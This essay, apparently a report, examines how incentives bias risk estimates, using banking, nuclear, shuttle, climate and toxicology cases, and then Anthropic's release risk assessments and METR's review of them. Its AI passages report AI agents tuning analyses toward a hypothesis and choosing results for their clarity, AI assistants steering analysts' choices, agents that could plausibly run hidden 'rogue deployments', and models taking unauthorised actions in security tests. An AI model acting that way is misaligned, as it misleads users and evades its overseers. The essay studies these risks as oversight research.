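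Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that the problem can arise even if a researcher runs only one analysis. An analyst can take a test's error rate at face value if they fixed their choices, such as which observations to exclude, before seeing the data. They can't if they made those choices afterward, even if each was reasonable, because different data might have led them to different, equally reasonable choices. Researchers accused of trying many analyses often reply that they ran just one, which does not answer this objection. An analyst who ran a risk model once, but made each choice with its likely effect on the total in mind, could truthfully give the same reply.

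### Where tuning can enter

Someone who wants a different result can get one without changing a probability. The table lists eight other things they could change. Its figures are invented, except those in the row on experts.

| Place | What someone chooses | How the choice can move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario list | Which routes to harm to include | Dropping a scenario worth $30 million brings a total of $125 million below the threshold |
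| Baseline | What to compare the new risk with | A risk of $125 million is $85 million above a world without AI at $40 million, but only $5 million above last year's AI model at $120 million |
| Risk indicator | Which benchmark represents attackers' abilities | The same AI system may do well on one benchmark and badly on another |
| Expert selection | Whom to ask | For one ransom scenario, human experts implied an increase in risk that could be over ten times what simulated experts implied |
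| Question wording | What the experts picture | Experts will probably give a lower number for "a criminal" than for "a criminal who already controls the machines" |
| Distribution shape | Which curve to fit | With limits of 100 and 1,000 and a peak of 200, a PERT curve has a mean of 317 and a triangular one a mean of 433 |
| Aggregation rule | How to combine the experts | If eight experts imply $100 million and one implies $5 billion, the mean is $644 million and the median $100 million |
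| Verbal label | Which word describes the result | A 2 percent chance could be "low" or "very low" |

Tuning is hard to see because each choice can have a respectable reason. When choosing scenarios, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method. They used past data, plausibility and the expected effect of AI to reduce these to a manageable set, and acknowledge that their selection favours historically common attacks. Another team could apply the same criteria and keep a different set.

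The team's instructions to the simulated experts include two reminders that could influence their estimates. The first is that an AI assistant's errors make an attack more likely to fail, which points towards a lower estimate. The second is that an AI system that is good at one task tends to be good at others, which points towards a higher one. Both reminders are sensible, and nothing suggests that the team wanted a particular answer. But deleting either could shift the estimates, and a reader who saw only the estimates would not know that the instructions had changed.

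A verdict or rating can change while the analysis behind it stays much the same. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told two AI agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. One agent concluded in favour of the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 without the instruction. The shift came in the verdict, and the agent quoted a decision rule set in advance in only 2 of its conclusions, down from 10. The other agent never loosened its standard of statistical significance. Risk ratings in words, like those in Anthropic's misalignment model, are especially open to this if no fixed rule connects them to numbers.

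### Applying the test in practice

Nobody can observe what an analyst would have concluded if the incentives had been reversed, so outsiders have to approximate the test. For a single expert, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend hypothetical bets. The expert gives a median, a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and the analyst offers the same reward for a bet on either side. Most experts strongly prefer one side, which makes it easy to persuade them to move the median. This can expose a number that the expert doesn't really believe, but an expert who intends to mislead can claim to be indifferent, because the bet is imaginary.

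Another approach is to give people with opposite preferences the same evidence. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had stated their views on immigration policy. All the teams then used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reported that pro-immigration teams found more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones, and traced the difference to choices of research design.

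Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that the association depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. So even with dozens of teams and their preferences on record, researchers have not settled whether motive affected the estimates, and an outsider examining one company's risk model has far less evidence.

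Researchers can come closer to running the test literally with AI analysts, by giving copies of one system the same data and changing only the stated preference. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) uses this design and distinguishes analysts who expect a result from analysts who seek it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different personas explored different sets of possible analyses.

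The newest agents may be harder to steer. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the persona did not appear to affect which analyses the agents chose, but the agents still chose by looking at results. One agent, whose instructions leaned in favour of immigration, ran the same analysis on six outcomes and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate". It apparently chose that outcome more for the clarity of the result than for its direction. This fits the definition of motivated tuning, but the counterfactual test misses it, because the agent might have led with a clear positive estimate just as readily. To catch this, a reviewer would also have to ask whether the analyst would have kept the value if the result had been unremarkable.

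A preference can also enter a risk model through an AI assistant. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned preferences to AI assistants. Expert analysts followed those preferences in 86 percent of choices, such as which outcome measure or target population to use. An expert may therefore unknowingly approve an estimate that reflects the assistant's preference.

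### Hard cases

Suppose a company hires a cybercrime expert known for thinking that AI helps criminals very little. The expert puts each of the four steps at 0.3, which implies an expected harm of about 16 million dollars. The expert sincerely believes these numbers and would give them even if they delayed the release, and so passes the test. But the company fails if it would have hired someone else had low numbers been unwelcome. Questioning the expert will not reveal this, because the company did the tuning when it chose whom to hire. A regulator that hires a known pessimist to justify a delay fails for the same reason.

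Suppose an expert who gains press attention or research funding from alarming estimates raises each of the four probabilities from 0.5 to 0.55, which lifts the expected harm from 125 million dollars to 183 million. This is tuning if the expert would have stayed at 0.5 had higher numbers made AI look safer, just as it would be for an employee who shades estimates downwards to protect a release. The expert may sincerely want to protect the public and may think that underestimates do more damage than overestimates. That is an argument for a declared margin or a lower threshold, which other people can see and dispute. The same test applies to both, though the pressure in a given case may be stronger on one side.

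The most difficult case is a value that changes after a justified complaint. Suppose that four of the seven inputs in the ransom example should be 10 percent lower and the other three 10 percent higher. Correcting all seven would bring the expected harm to 109 million dollars, still above the threshold. The company's staff look only for values that are too high, find all four and prove that they are wrong. The analysts correct them, and the estimate falls to 82 million. Those four inputs are now right, but the estimate is further from 109 million than the original 125 million was. The choice of which inputs to check therefore fails the test, even though the new values pass it.

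In *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*, Peters argues that this kind of one-sided effort is not always illegitimate, because people who are driven to confirm a conclusion can make a group more reliable even if their own reasoning suffers. In the example, an equally determined campaign group would look for the values that are too low and find the other three errors. Together, the two biased parties would bring the estimate to the correct 109 million dollars. But this works only if both can examine the inputs, and a company that keeps its risk model private will hear only from its own side.

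## How pressure has moved risk estimates in other fields

Banking comes closest to a real test of whether incentives move risk estimates. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks can calculate their capital requirement with their own risk models, and a lower estimate of risk means a lower requirement. Estimates can also be checked against outcomes fairly soon, because borrowers either repay or default and trades either make or lose money.

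### Estimates for the same borrower

The main input to a bank's loan model is the probability that a firm will default within the next year. Banks that lend to the same firm all estimate the same number, since a default on one loan usually counts as a default on the others.

German supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, some of a bank's loans had capital requirements that depended on its own estimates of default probability, while others had fixed requirements, but the bank made estimates for both. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to get close to the counterfactual test. They compared estimates for firms that borrowed from two banks at once, where one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement and the other's did not. For the same firm in the same year, the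 estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not.

Their data cover 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted their own models. The averages for those 45 banks between 2008 and 2012 show the same gap, and show that results did not justify it.

| | Loans where the estimate affects capital | Loans where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
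| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks reported less risk on the first group of loans but charged more for them, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew the loans were risky. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital, an increase of 76 percent over the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans.

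Supervisors gave priority to models with good data, and those models were better at telling defaulters from other borrowers. Their estimates should therefore have been closer to the truth, so the errors probably didn't arise just because banks moved unusual portfolios to the new system first. Behn and colleagues also ran comparisons limited to loans where the estimate affected capital. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low number, gave the same firm a lower probability of default than better-capitalised banks did.

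It is less clear how the estimates came to be low. When the banks moved an existing loan to the new system, its estimate did not fall significantly. Supervisors would have noticed a general reduction. But for loans issued in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans issued the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions that are hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers. They say their paper is not about outright fraud.

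Another possible explanation is innocent: the winner's curse. If several banks compete to lend to a firm, the bank with the most optimistic model of that firm will tend to offer the best terms and win the business. Its risk estimate will then be too low on average, even if nobody has adjusted a parameter. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they reply that a bank that believed its model's low estimate would not have charged higher interest. This reply is good but not conclusive, because banks could change interest rates freely, whereas frequent departures from an approved model would have attracted the supervisor's attention. The study is therefore strong evidence that the capital rules lowered the reported risk estimates, but weaker evidence that people chose those estimates for their effect.

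### Capital-poor banks in the United States

American regulators collect risk estimates from banks that fund large loans together. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's default probabilities were on average 25 percent below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69 percent above it.

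The low estimates tended to come from banks with little capital relative to their risk. Across whole loan portfolios, estimated default probabilities differed by as much as one percentage point between banks with low and high capital. For a typical loan, a difference of that size could change the amount that counts towards the capital requirement by 33 percent.

Plosser and Santos then tried to rule out other explanations for the link between low capital and optimistic estimates. A bank that is comfortable with risk might both hold little capital and make optimistic estimates, so they compared each bank with itself over time, and the link remained. A bank might also join only the loans it is unusually optimistic about, so they looked separately at newly issued loans that the bank had arranged and could hardly have stayed out of. The link was even stronger for these loans. It was weaker for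 borrowers listed on the stock market, because more public information about them leaves banks less room for discretion.

Unlike the German study, this one did not check the estimates against defaults, so the capital-poor banks may have been too optimistic or the others too pessimistic. Some of the banks were still in a trial period when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, although they had reason to develop models that would benefit them later.

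The two studies also differ on where the bias should be largest. Required capital rises steeply with estimated risk for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues expected more underreporting on safe loans, where a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital, and found it. Plosser and Santos expected banks short of capital to lower their estimates more on risky loans, where saving the same amount takes a larger cut, and their results also matched their prediction. They measured bias in percentage points, and the same proportional cut is larger in percentage points for a risky loan, so the two findings may both be correct. But because the motive to save capital could explain either pattern, finding one of them is only weak evidence for that motive.

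Differences between banks' risk estimates are not evidence of motive on their own. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that their default probabilities for the same loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute disagreement about shared loans partly to differences between credit models, as well as to incentives and private information. The case against the capital-poor banks is that their estimates differ in the direction that benefits them, and differ more where outsiders can check less.

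### Trading losses and the fifth breach

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading, usually as value-at-risk, or VaR. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of 50 million dollars at 99 percent confidence expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Such a day is called a breach. Breaches are a much better test of honesty than losses. If a cautious bank and a reckless one both report honestly, the reckless bank will report a higher VaR, so the two should have the same rate of breaches.

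*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations of value-at-risk (VaR) figures and breaches, which are days when losses exceeded VaR, from large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate 99% VaR should average 0.63 breaches. The actual average was 0.54, so the banks did not understate their risk over the whole period. But a bank had 1.17 more breaches in a quarter when its own capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of that quarter.

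The financial crisis is a rival explanation. Average breaches rose to 1.52 per quarter in 2007–2009, when many banks were losing capital and markets moved in ways that no model had predicted. Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own record, which removes the effect of a shock that hit all banks equally. But badly prepared banks may have both lost more capital and had models that failed more often.

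To deal with this, they used a threshold in the rules. Regulators count a bank's breaches over the past year. Up to four bring no penalty, and the fifth brings closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to report a VaR high enough to avoid another, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty and has less to lose from reporting a low one. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it.

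The comparison depends on models not suddenly getting worse between the fourth breach and the fifth. That assumption seems reasonable, though a bank with five breaches probably has a somewhat worse model than a bank with four. Together with the link to capital, the comparison makes a good case that incentives affected the reports. It also shows that the same institution can be careful in one quarter and careless in another, so a clean record from a quiet period gives limited reassurance about how it will estimate risk under pressure.

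None of this shows which parameters the banks changed. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, looked for them in the public reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. They concentrated on three decisions that the rules leave to the bank:

- **How to simulate losses.** Banks that generated random scenarios, instead of replaying past market movements, reported about 10 percent more risk.
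- **How to get a ten-day figure.** Banks that scaled up a one-day figure, instead of modelling ten days directly, reported about 13 percent more.
- **How much history to use.** Banks that used more than the required one year of data reported about 50 percent more.

If these effects multiply, a bank that makes the less cautious choice all three times will report about 46 percent less risk than one that makes the cautious choice each time (1 / (1.10 × 1.13 × 1.50) = 0.54). The rules permit all of these choices, and in calm markets the lower figures did not lead to frequent breaches. Banks with little capital were about 30 percent less likely to make the cautious choices. In the 2026 version of the paper, banks using a less cautious simulation method also had higher actual market risk while reporting less of it. Some banks surely had reasons other than lowering their reported risk, since replaying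 past movements is simpler and easier to explain to managers. The study is better evidence of how far the rules let banks lower their reported risk than of why each bank did so.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. In January 2012 the position pushed the office over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit, and the whole bank over its own limit for four days. At the end of the month the office adopted a new VaR model. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had access to emails, reported in 2013 that the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million and that the traders kept adding to the position. The position eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

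The bank's own task force, which also reported in 2013, found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled by copying data by hand. One formula wrongly divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Since the sum is twice the average, this probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from 67 million dollars to 129 million.

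The formula looks like an honest mistake. Staff had also begun work on the new model in 2011 and believed that the old one overstated the risk. The better evidence of motive is the task force's finding that the office pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish quickly, which may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. It is hard to imagine the office pushing as hard for a model that doubled its VaR while it was over its limit. Somebody would probably have looked for the cause of an error that raised the figure, but this one lowered it and went through. The case therefore meets the definition of motivated tuning through selective checking, whatever the person who typed the formula intended. It is a single case, and it became public only because the losses were enormous.

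### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

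After years of criticism of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulatory work, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis and colleagues reported in 1978 that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were confident that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. They blamed poor data, weak statistical methods and the difficulty of estimating how often one cause disables several safety systems at once. They also found the study hard for outsiders to follow and its summary a poor description of its contents, but they thought the basic method was sound and should be used more widely.

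In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

As with the number of attackers in the ransom example, too narrow a range lowers the mean even if the central estimate stays the same. Suppose analysts' median estimate for the probability of a core melt is one in 20,000, and they allow a 5 percent chance that the true figure is more than five times that. If they use a lognormal curve, which treats errors by the same factor in either direction as equally likely, the mean probability is 1.6 times the median, or about one in 12,000. If they should have allowed a 5 percent chance of a figure more than 25 times the median, the mean is 6.8 times the median, or about one in 2,900, and the expected number of accidents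 roughly quadruples.

The evidence that the sponsor's interest in a reassuring answer shaped the study is weak. The narrow ranges and the meteorite comparison both served that interest, but ordinary overconfidence would also explain the narrow ranges, and Lewis and colleagues found errors that overstated the risk as well as errors that understated it. The presentation is more suspicious than the analysis, because whoever writes a summary chooses what to compare a risk with. Nuclear regulators later developed more formal ways of collecting expert judgement, partly to get ranges that reflected the uncertainty more honestly.

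### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

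The officer responsible for public safety at the launch site had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about one in 24. After allowing for improvements, the officer thought a failure rate of one in 100 might be achievable with special care. NASA officials objected that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply to a crewed vehicle because its probability of success had to be very close to one, which treats a requirement as evidence that it has been met.

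NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011, a rate of about one in 68. Feynman spoke to the engineers after *Challenger* had exploded, so counting that loss slightly favors their estimate. A fairer test uses only the 110 later flights. NASA lost one more shuttle in that period, *Columbia* in 2003, even though it had redesigned the boosters after the first accident. Over 110 flights, the engineers' estimate of one in 100 gives 1.1 expected losses, while management's estimate of one in 100,000 gives about a one in 900 chance of any loss.

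So the managers were badly wrong, but that doesn't establish that their estimate was motivated. Feynman offered two explanations. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to protect its funding, or they may have believed the figure because they had so little communication with their engineers. Managers and engineers differed in their incentives, but also in what they knew and how close they were to the hardware. We can't tell from the record which of these differences caused the error, and nobody asked the same people for an estimate under different incentives. The example shows that two groups in one organisation can give very different estimates, and that the group with more authority can give the worse one.

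### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies use it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. Because the harm continues for centuries, the estimate depends on models of the climate and the economy, and many of the parameters in these models are set by judgment. The estimate has also changed with the party in power.

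| Government estimate | Harm per ton emitted in 2020 | Discount rate | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, 2016 | about $50 | 3% | The world's |
| First Trump administration | about $7 | 3% | The United States' |
| First Trump administration, alternative | about $1 | 7% | The United States' |
| Biden administration, 2021 | about $51 | 3% | The world's |
| Biden administration, 2023 | about $190 | 2% | The world's |

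In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the earlier estimates and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping the measure.

Most of these swings come from policy inputs, although they resemble an extreme case of tuning. The estimate fell from about 50 dollars to 7 because the agencies stopped counting harm outside the United States. They used the same three models and the same 3 percent discount rate, and needed no new claim about the climate. The discount rate determines how much less a future harm counts than a present one. A thousand dollars of damage a century from now counts as 138 dollars today at 2 percent, 52 dollars at 3 percent and little more than one dollar at 7 percent. People can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give future generations, and the agencies published the rates they used, so anyone could recalculate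 the result with a different one.

The rise from 51 to 190 dollars reflects both updated science and economics and a lower discount rate. The new official estimate relied partly on a 2022 article in *Nature* by Rennert and colleagues, which arrived at 185 dollars with a 2 percent rate and 80 dollars with 3 percent. Compared with the old 51 dollars, these figures suggest that updated science and economics raised the estimate by a factor of roughly 1.6, and the lower discount rate raised it by a further factor of roughly 2.3. Even the discount rate isn't purely a matter of values, because part of the argument for lowering it was that market interest rates had fallen.

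The economist Robert Pindyck made a more serious criticism that applies to governments of either party. In articles from 2013 and 2017, he argued that modellers have so much freedom to choose parameters and equations that they can get almost any result they want. He was especially critical of the damage function, the equation that converts a rise in temperature into a loss of income, because hardly any theory or data supported it at high temperatures. Governments can hide a preference in the damage function far more easily than in a published discount rate. Pindyck's argument shows that such tuning is possible, but it isn't evidence that any government did it. As evidence about motive, the changes between administrations mainly show that elected governments have different values and state them openly.

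### Toxicology and its funders

Bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings, can imitate the hormone oestrogen. Toxicologists have long disagreed about whether small doses do harm. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 published animal studies of low doses. An effect was reported in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 industry-funded ones.

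Chance cannot explain a difference of that size, but the two groups of studies differed in more than their funding. Industry mostly paid for large studies that followed official testing guidelines, gave the chemical by mouth and looked for standard signs of harm, such as changes in organ weight. University researchers more often ran small experiments, sometimes injected the chemical, and looked for subtler effects. Defenders of the industry studies argue that small experiments produce more false alarms and that journals prefer to publish positive results. Academics whose next grant depends on finding an effect also have an incentive to report one.

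Vom Saal and Hughes replied that design was part of the problem, since some of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. If a sponsor picked that strain because it would probably show nothing, the choice was tuning, even if every later measurement was honest. But the laboratory may have used the same rats for decades out of habit, and we can't distinguish between these explanations by counting results by funder.

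US government agencies later tried to settle the matter with a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA, which combined a large guideline study with experiments by 14 university groups on animals raised under the same conditions. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration said the guideline study supported its view that permitted uses of BPA were safe, while several of the university groups reported effects at low doses. Industry funded neither side, so much of the disagreement evidently persists even when the sponsors don't differ. This makes the original 94-to-nothing count weaker evidence of motive than it first appears.

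### What recurs across the cases

The most convincing results come from banks, where researchers could compare risk estimates for the same borrower under different incentives. Evidence from other fields is often weaker because the effect of pressure is harder to test. Nobody can repeat the Reactor Safety Study with a different sponsor, so the lack of proof there doesn't show that its estimates were free of pressure.

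Many small choices distort risk estimates more than any bold falsehood. The trading desks could nearly halve a VaR by combining three defensible settings, and the German banks' errors accumulated in new loans without a visible cut to the risk estimates for old ones.

Limits and thresholds matter because they change the consequences of reporting slightly more risk. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office rushed its new model through approval while the office was over a limit, and banks' reporting differed sharply on either side of the fifth breach. The timing of a model change can therefore suggest that pressure influenced it, even when the technical justification is sound.

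Understated uncertainty is harder to interpret because overconfidence can also cause it. Groups with different interests disagreed deeply in the shuttle estimates and the bisphenol A count, while the disagreement over the social cost of carbon is mostly an open one about values. In these three cases, knowing who benefits from a number is a reason to examine it more closely, but it is little help in judging how far the number is from the truth.

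## Risk estimates made inside AI developers

AI developers estimate the risk of their own models before deciding whether to release them. Researchers can't check these estimates the way they checked those of the German banks, because no two developers assess the same model under different incentives, so they must rely on what the companies publish. In the best documented case, an outside reviewer also saw the questions that produced the published answer.

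### A survey of sixteen employees

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy required the company to judge whether the model had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses this threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model might speed up AI research so much that current ways of assessing and limiting risk would stop working.

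Automated tests no longer showed clearly whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the release, describes a task in which the model had to make code run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, and the model reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, the model scored 0.613 on a set of small research projects, just above the 0.6 limit that Anthropic had chosen for ruling the threshold out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

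The survey asked whether better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five people first gave answers implying that the model was at or near this threshold. Anthropic contacted all five and afterwards reported that nobody thought the model met it.

| Answer | At first | After follow-up, as Anthropic reported it | After follow-up, as METR would report it |
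|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic explained that several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. When asked, the five turned out to have been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or rated the model's abilities lower on reflection. In the Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

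### METR's review

METR, the evaluation organisation, published its review of this rating in May 2026. Its most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50 percent. METR pointed out that the answers to that question alone were consistent with any risk between 0 and 50 percent. If eleven employees privately put the chance at 10 percent and the other five came down to 40 percent after the follow-up, all sixteen would choose the lowest answer, but their estimates would average 19 percent. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting staff enter any percentage.

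The survey's wording was also slanted. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for its next level of safeguards, and its introduction told staff that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor problem but thought it might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

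METR also called the follow-ups a minor problem. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to expect that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone in this case, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR's own research had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, who had believed that the tools were helping. This suggests that the answers from Anthropic's staff are weak evidence in either direction. It gives no reason to think that the staff underrated the model, since the developers had overrated their tools.

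The survey asked only about full replacement, so it would have left a gap in the argument even if it had been done perfectly. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction could still speed up AI research enormously. Anthropic also treated automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably reasonable but wanted an explicit argument for it.

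METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Much of this reassurance came after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model. A separate assessment of the risk of sabotage by the model also relied partly on evidence from after the release. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident without several weeks of public use with no major incidents.

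Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the text. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report to say that one respondent had never answered the survey question directly, and to describe the software improvements in that question as "modest", as the survey had.

### Would Anthropic have checked the other answers?

The counterfactual test for motivated tuning is easiest to apply to the follow-up. Anthropic had a good reason to question people whose answers seemed inconsistent, but it contacted all five employees when only several had given such answers. METR describes the follow-up as selective, aimed at the employees whose answers implied more risk. Reassuring answers can be inconsistent too. At least one of the sixteen estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 700 percent, to eight times the output. If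 that person also thought the model was unlikely to replace a junior colleague, Anthropic had reason to question them as well.

Checking only the high answers could have skewed the count. Suppose that two of the five high answers and two of the eleven low ones came from misreading the question. If Anthropic had checked everyone, the number of high answers would have stayed at five, but checking only those five would have reduced it to three.

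The follow-up therefore fails the test unless Anthropic would have pursued surprising low answers just as readily, and Anthropic has published nothing that settles this. The test can't show that anyone wanted a particular count, or that the final count was wrong, since all five may have misunderstood the question.

The choice of respondents raises a similar doubt. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time it deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles, and their estimates of the productivity gain were lower than those in the earlier surveys. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it. Both points are sound, so the change is defensible, but it also made the evidence more reassuring.

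There are two reasons to doubt that the motive was strong. First, crossing the threshold would have added little to Anthropic's obligations, because it already applied the required security standard and had already promised to write the required analysis of misalignment risk for any model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Second, Anthropic published the original split of eleven, three and two in the system card, where it called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It is unlikely to have done so if it was set on hiding the disagreement. But the Risk Report, which contains the overall rating, gave only the final count, so someone who read only that document would have seen a unanimous panel.

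### What "very low" leaves open

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic described the risk from automated research as "low" in one passage and "very low" in another. It attached no number to "very low" and wrote that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk over ten months show how much can change while the label stays the same. The first rating appears in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

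| Date | AI systems | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

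In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but kept the label "very low." Because the label has no defined boundary, readers can't tell whether Anthropic was right to keep it, and Anthropic could keep or change it without contradicting itself. If "very low" had meant anything below 1 percent, the risk could still have risen ninetyfold, from 0.01 percent to 0.9 percent, without leaving the category, but readers would at least have known the ceiling.

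In June, Anthropic (2026) changed "low" to "very low" in a summary to match a later section of the same document. This probably corrected a simple mistake. But neither term was defined, so nobody could have used a definition to tell which was wrong.

In February, Anthropic reasoned from its low risk ratings that its continued development and release of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The result of such a test can depend on how low the risk is. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a probability of one in 10,000 gives 100,000 expected deaths, while one in 100 gives 10 million. Some people would call both probabilities very low, yet the benefits might outweigh the first figure and not the second.

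Numerical boundaries would also tempt developers to adjust their estimates. Banks behaved differently on either side of the fifth breach, and a developer with an estimate of 1.1 percent and a boundary at 1 percent would have a reason to revisit its inputs. The advantage of numerical boundaries is that outsiders could see the estimate change and ask why.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also summarises the result in words, without probabilities, although METR had urged Anthropic to let its own staff answer in percentages. METR found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not hide a large one from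 an active investigation by the company.

These claims are more specific than a rating. METR's second claim would be false if agents hid a large deployment from an active investigation, whereas a rating of "very low" is compatible with almost anything short of a catastrophe. But a decision maker still can't learn from these claims how likely a rogue deployment is, and "plausibly" is no more precisely defined than "low".

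### A rating that went up

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rise counts against the simplest suspicion, that a company's ratings only move in the direction that suits it. Anthropic had disclosed the three break-ins by its models on July 30. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both disclosures.

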